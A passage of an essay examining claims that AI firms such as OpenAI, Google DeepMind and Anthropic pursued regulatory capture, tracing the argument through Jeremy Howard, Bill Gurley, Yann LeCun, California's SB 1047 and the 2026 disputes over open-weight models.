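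Not everyone who distrusted Altman wanted less regulation. Bryson (2023), in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, accused him of asking governments to help his company stay dominant in the market. But she also objected to OpenAI's offer to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects from licenses and audits, because she thought it implied that AI was not a product. Open-source developers worried instead that the exemption would be too narrow.

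### Stability AI and Jeremy Howard

Stability AI (2023), the company behind the open image generator Stable Diffusion, argued for open models in a letter to Senators Blumenthal and Hawley on May 13, three days before Altman testified. The letter did not accuse anyone of regulatory capture. The company argued that outsiders can inspect open models for risks, and that a bank or hospital can adapt one without handing confidential data to a supplier. It also said that open models make it easier for new companies to compete, and cited a news report on the leaked Google memo. It warned that overbroad rules could eliminate open innovation.

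Stability AI had an obvious commercial interest in this, but it was willing to accept some rules. It suggested that cloud companies report very large training runs to the authorities, and that the government consider security guidelines for developers of highly capable models that meet set criteria for serious risk. This is close to the registration that Altman mentioned in his written testimony. Stability AI did not explain how a developer could follow strict security guidelines and still publish its weights.

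Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, developed the argument much further that July in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a response to proposals by Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that general-purpose tools can always be used to do harm. Nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat, and he thought the same was true of a general-purpose AI model. Regulators who insist on guaranteed safety would therefore have to deny the public access to the model and allow only a restricted service, like the chat interface to GPT-4.

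The people inside the company still have the full model and can retrain it, study its weights and use it to help build the next one, so their lead grows. Howard argued that licensing adds to that lead because a newcomer needs permission to build a model as good as the best existing one. Licensing also creates a board that decides who may have the technology, and if AI becomes extremely powerful, control of that board will be very valuable.

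Howard did not think licensing would keep the technology away from dangerous people. Weights are only numbers, so a thief can copy them, and he estimated that a rich organization could train its own model for about $100 million. Licensing would mostly exclude people who could not afford to train a model and would not steal one. This argument is weaker if the license covers training as well as release, since the rich organization would then need one too. Howard replied that limits on training are unenforceable because volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet, but this was implausible for models that cost $100 million to train.

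Kilcher was impatient with talk of catastrophe, but Howard built his argument on it. If AI progress stalls, Howard wrote, licensing might let some companies capture a fairly valuable market, and "we can live with it". His main fear was that AI would become as powerful as Altman expected while only a few companies controlled it. Pointing out that AI is dangerous therefore doesn't answer Howard, because the more powerful the technology is, the worse it would be for a few companies to control it.

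He wanted governments to regulate the use of AI instead of its development. People who did harm with a model would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass a safety check. This does not answer the objection from Anderljung and colleagues that punishment may come too late.

Howard noted that many of that paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, but little of his reasoning depends on their motives. Two of them, Jade Leung of OpenAI and Markus Anderljung, gave him early drafts, and a third, Yo Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticism. They would probably have been less generous if they had been trying to pass a self-serving law without their competitors noticing.

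### Investors and Meta

Venture capitalists also made this argument. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) describes a September talk in Los Angeles at which Gurley, a partner at the investment firm Benchmark, had the audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" Gurley had once backed Tropos Networks, whose equipment let cities offer free wireless internet. He said Verizon and Comcast then used lobbyists to push protective bills through the Pennsylvania legislature, and similar rules spread to other states.

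Gurley then showed a headline about Altman's testimony. He said that the leading AI companies were giving the government a negative message about open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". Unlike Kilcher, he tied the request for regulation directly to open models, and some evidence supported the connection. In March, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever had said that releasing powerful models openly was a bad idea, and that competition was then a more important reason for secrecy than safety was. But he was explaining why OpenAI kept its own models closed, not why it wanted others to need licenses. Gurley also had a financial interest, since, as Mollman pointed out, venture capitalists may profit if their startups can challenge the leaders.

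Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known accusation on October 29, 2023, a date given by DailyAI. In a post on X that the forum thread *Regulate Us!* reproduces at length, he wrote that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He said the scientists who warned of catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were not lobbying for profit but were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research.

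LeCun's version is fairer than Kilcher's remark about "doomers", because it can be true even if some worried scientists are not after money or attention. Hinton had left Google that May so he could talk freely about the risks. But LeCun's own employer had a lot to lose from limits on open models.

Hassabis answered two days later. According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, he denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He worried about present harms such as misinformation, about criminals repurposing AI, and about whether people could control far more capable systems later. He wanted to start discussing regulation well before such systems arrived. This doesn't prove he was sincere, but he gave a reason for caution about open release that has nothing to do with market share, because people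 need access to a model before they can misuse it.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the dispute moved to SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California that February. *SB-1047, ChatGPT and AI’s Game of Thrones*, a forum post, follows the bill through 11 amendments. The first draft would have required developers of the largest models to determine that a model was safe before training it, certify their compliance every year, and be able to shut the model down, but it did not require a license.

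The draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and models expected to perform about as well. The second group could have come to include small developers' models as training costs fell. A later amendment limited the bill to models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The first Llama had reportedly cost Meta $20 million, so it would have been well below that threshold.

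Opponents still said that the bill would hurt small developers most. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, wrote that it would stifle the open-source community and harm universities and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. The forum post's author thought that open-source developers were fighting an ideological battle, since the amended bill would not have covered them. But they relied heavily on Meta. If Meta had stopped publishing weights because of the risk of liability, projects like OpenAssistant would have lost the models they built on, without falling under the law themselves.

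The companies' positions did not fit the theory that incumbents want regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the matter, which was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency. Anthropic asked for the bill to be weakened and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and called it the bare minimum for effective regulation.

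Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models to protect small developers, and Newsom objected that this limit could give the public a false sense of security.

Investors continued to blame the incumbents for licensing proposals that year. Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in an opinion article that big technology companies had used Senate forums in late 2023 to promote licensing that would largely cut out competitors. In April 2026, he and his colleague Perault argued in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that talk of licensing and bills like SB 1047 had discouraged American open development and helped China take the lead in open models. But the licensing proposals had failed, and Meta had kept releasing Llama models during the debate, so the talk may have mattered less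 than they thought.

### Anthropic as the incumbent

By late 2025 Anthropic had become the main target of the accusation. That November the company reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open models. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

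LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, as TechCentral.ie reported, but he kept making the argument. In January 2026 the CFA Institute (2026) quoted him telling investment professionals that regulating research and development would "create regulatory capture by big tech". He wanted governments to regulate the deployment of AI instead. This suggests his view did not depend on his job at Meta.

In July 2026, the heads of the three companies LeCun had named all wanted outside testing of frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a release, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, and Altman proposed a US-led international one. According to the article, these companies already had the lawyers and security teams needed for certification, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder.

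Six days later, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Sacks replied that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition" (quoted in PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, 2026). After OpenAI and Google signed the open-weights letter, Anthropic was the only leading lab that had not.

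Amodei responded on July 27. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he acknowledged that a ban would protect American labs like his from competition but said "that has never been my goal". He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt, much as in Altman's 2023 plan.

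Amodei also challenged the belief, central to Howard's essay, that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In his example, as summarized by PPC Land, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years to put in place. He thought testing should settle the question. Testing is a better answer to the charge of regulatory capture than a denial, because outsiders can judge it without knowing his motives.

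A more damaging claim came from an anonymous source, who said that leading AI labs or their allies approached the Trump administration every three to five months with a proposal to ban open-source models. If this is true, the suspicion of the closed labs is partly justified. But in PPC Land's account, the source did not name a lab, and "allies" could mean almost anyone.

### Kilcher's influence

Kilcher was an early and visible critic with a large audience, but no one is known to have cited his post or video when making the argument later. The post's only known reuse is in a collection of reactions. Howard thanked 15 people by name for their help and conversation, but not Kilcher. Gurley quoted the economist George Stigler, who had written that industries acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. DP Tribune's *Should AI development require a license* credited the warning about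 capture to "critics on social media" in general.

Some of Kilcher's viewers may have got the idea from him without crediting him, but they could also have heard it from Marcus at the hearing or from many other people that week. Kilcher's November interview came after Howard's essay, Gurley's talk and LeCun's post, so he may have borrowed from them.
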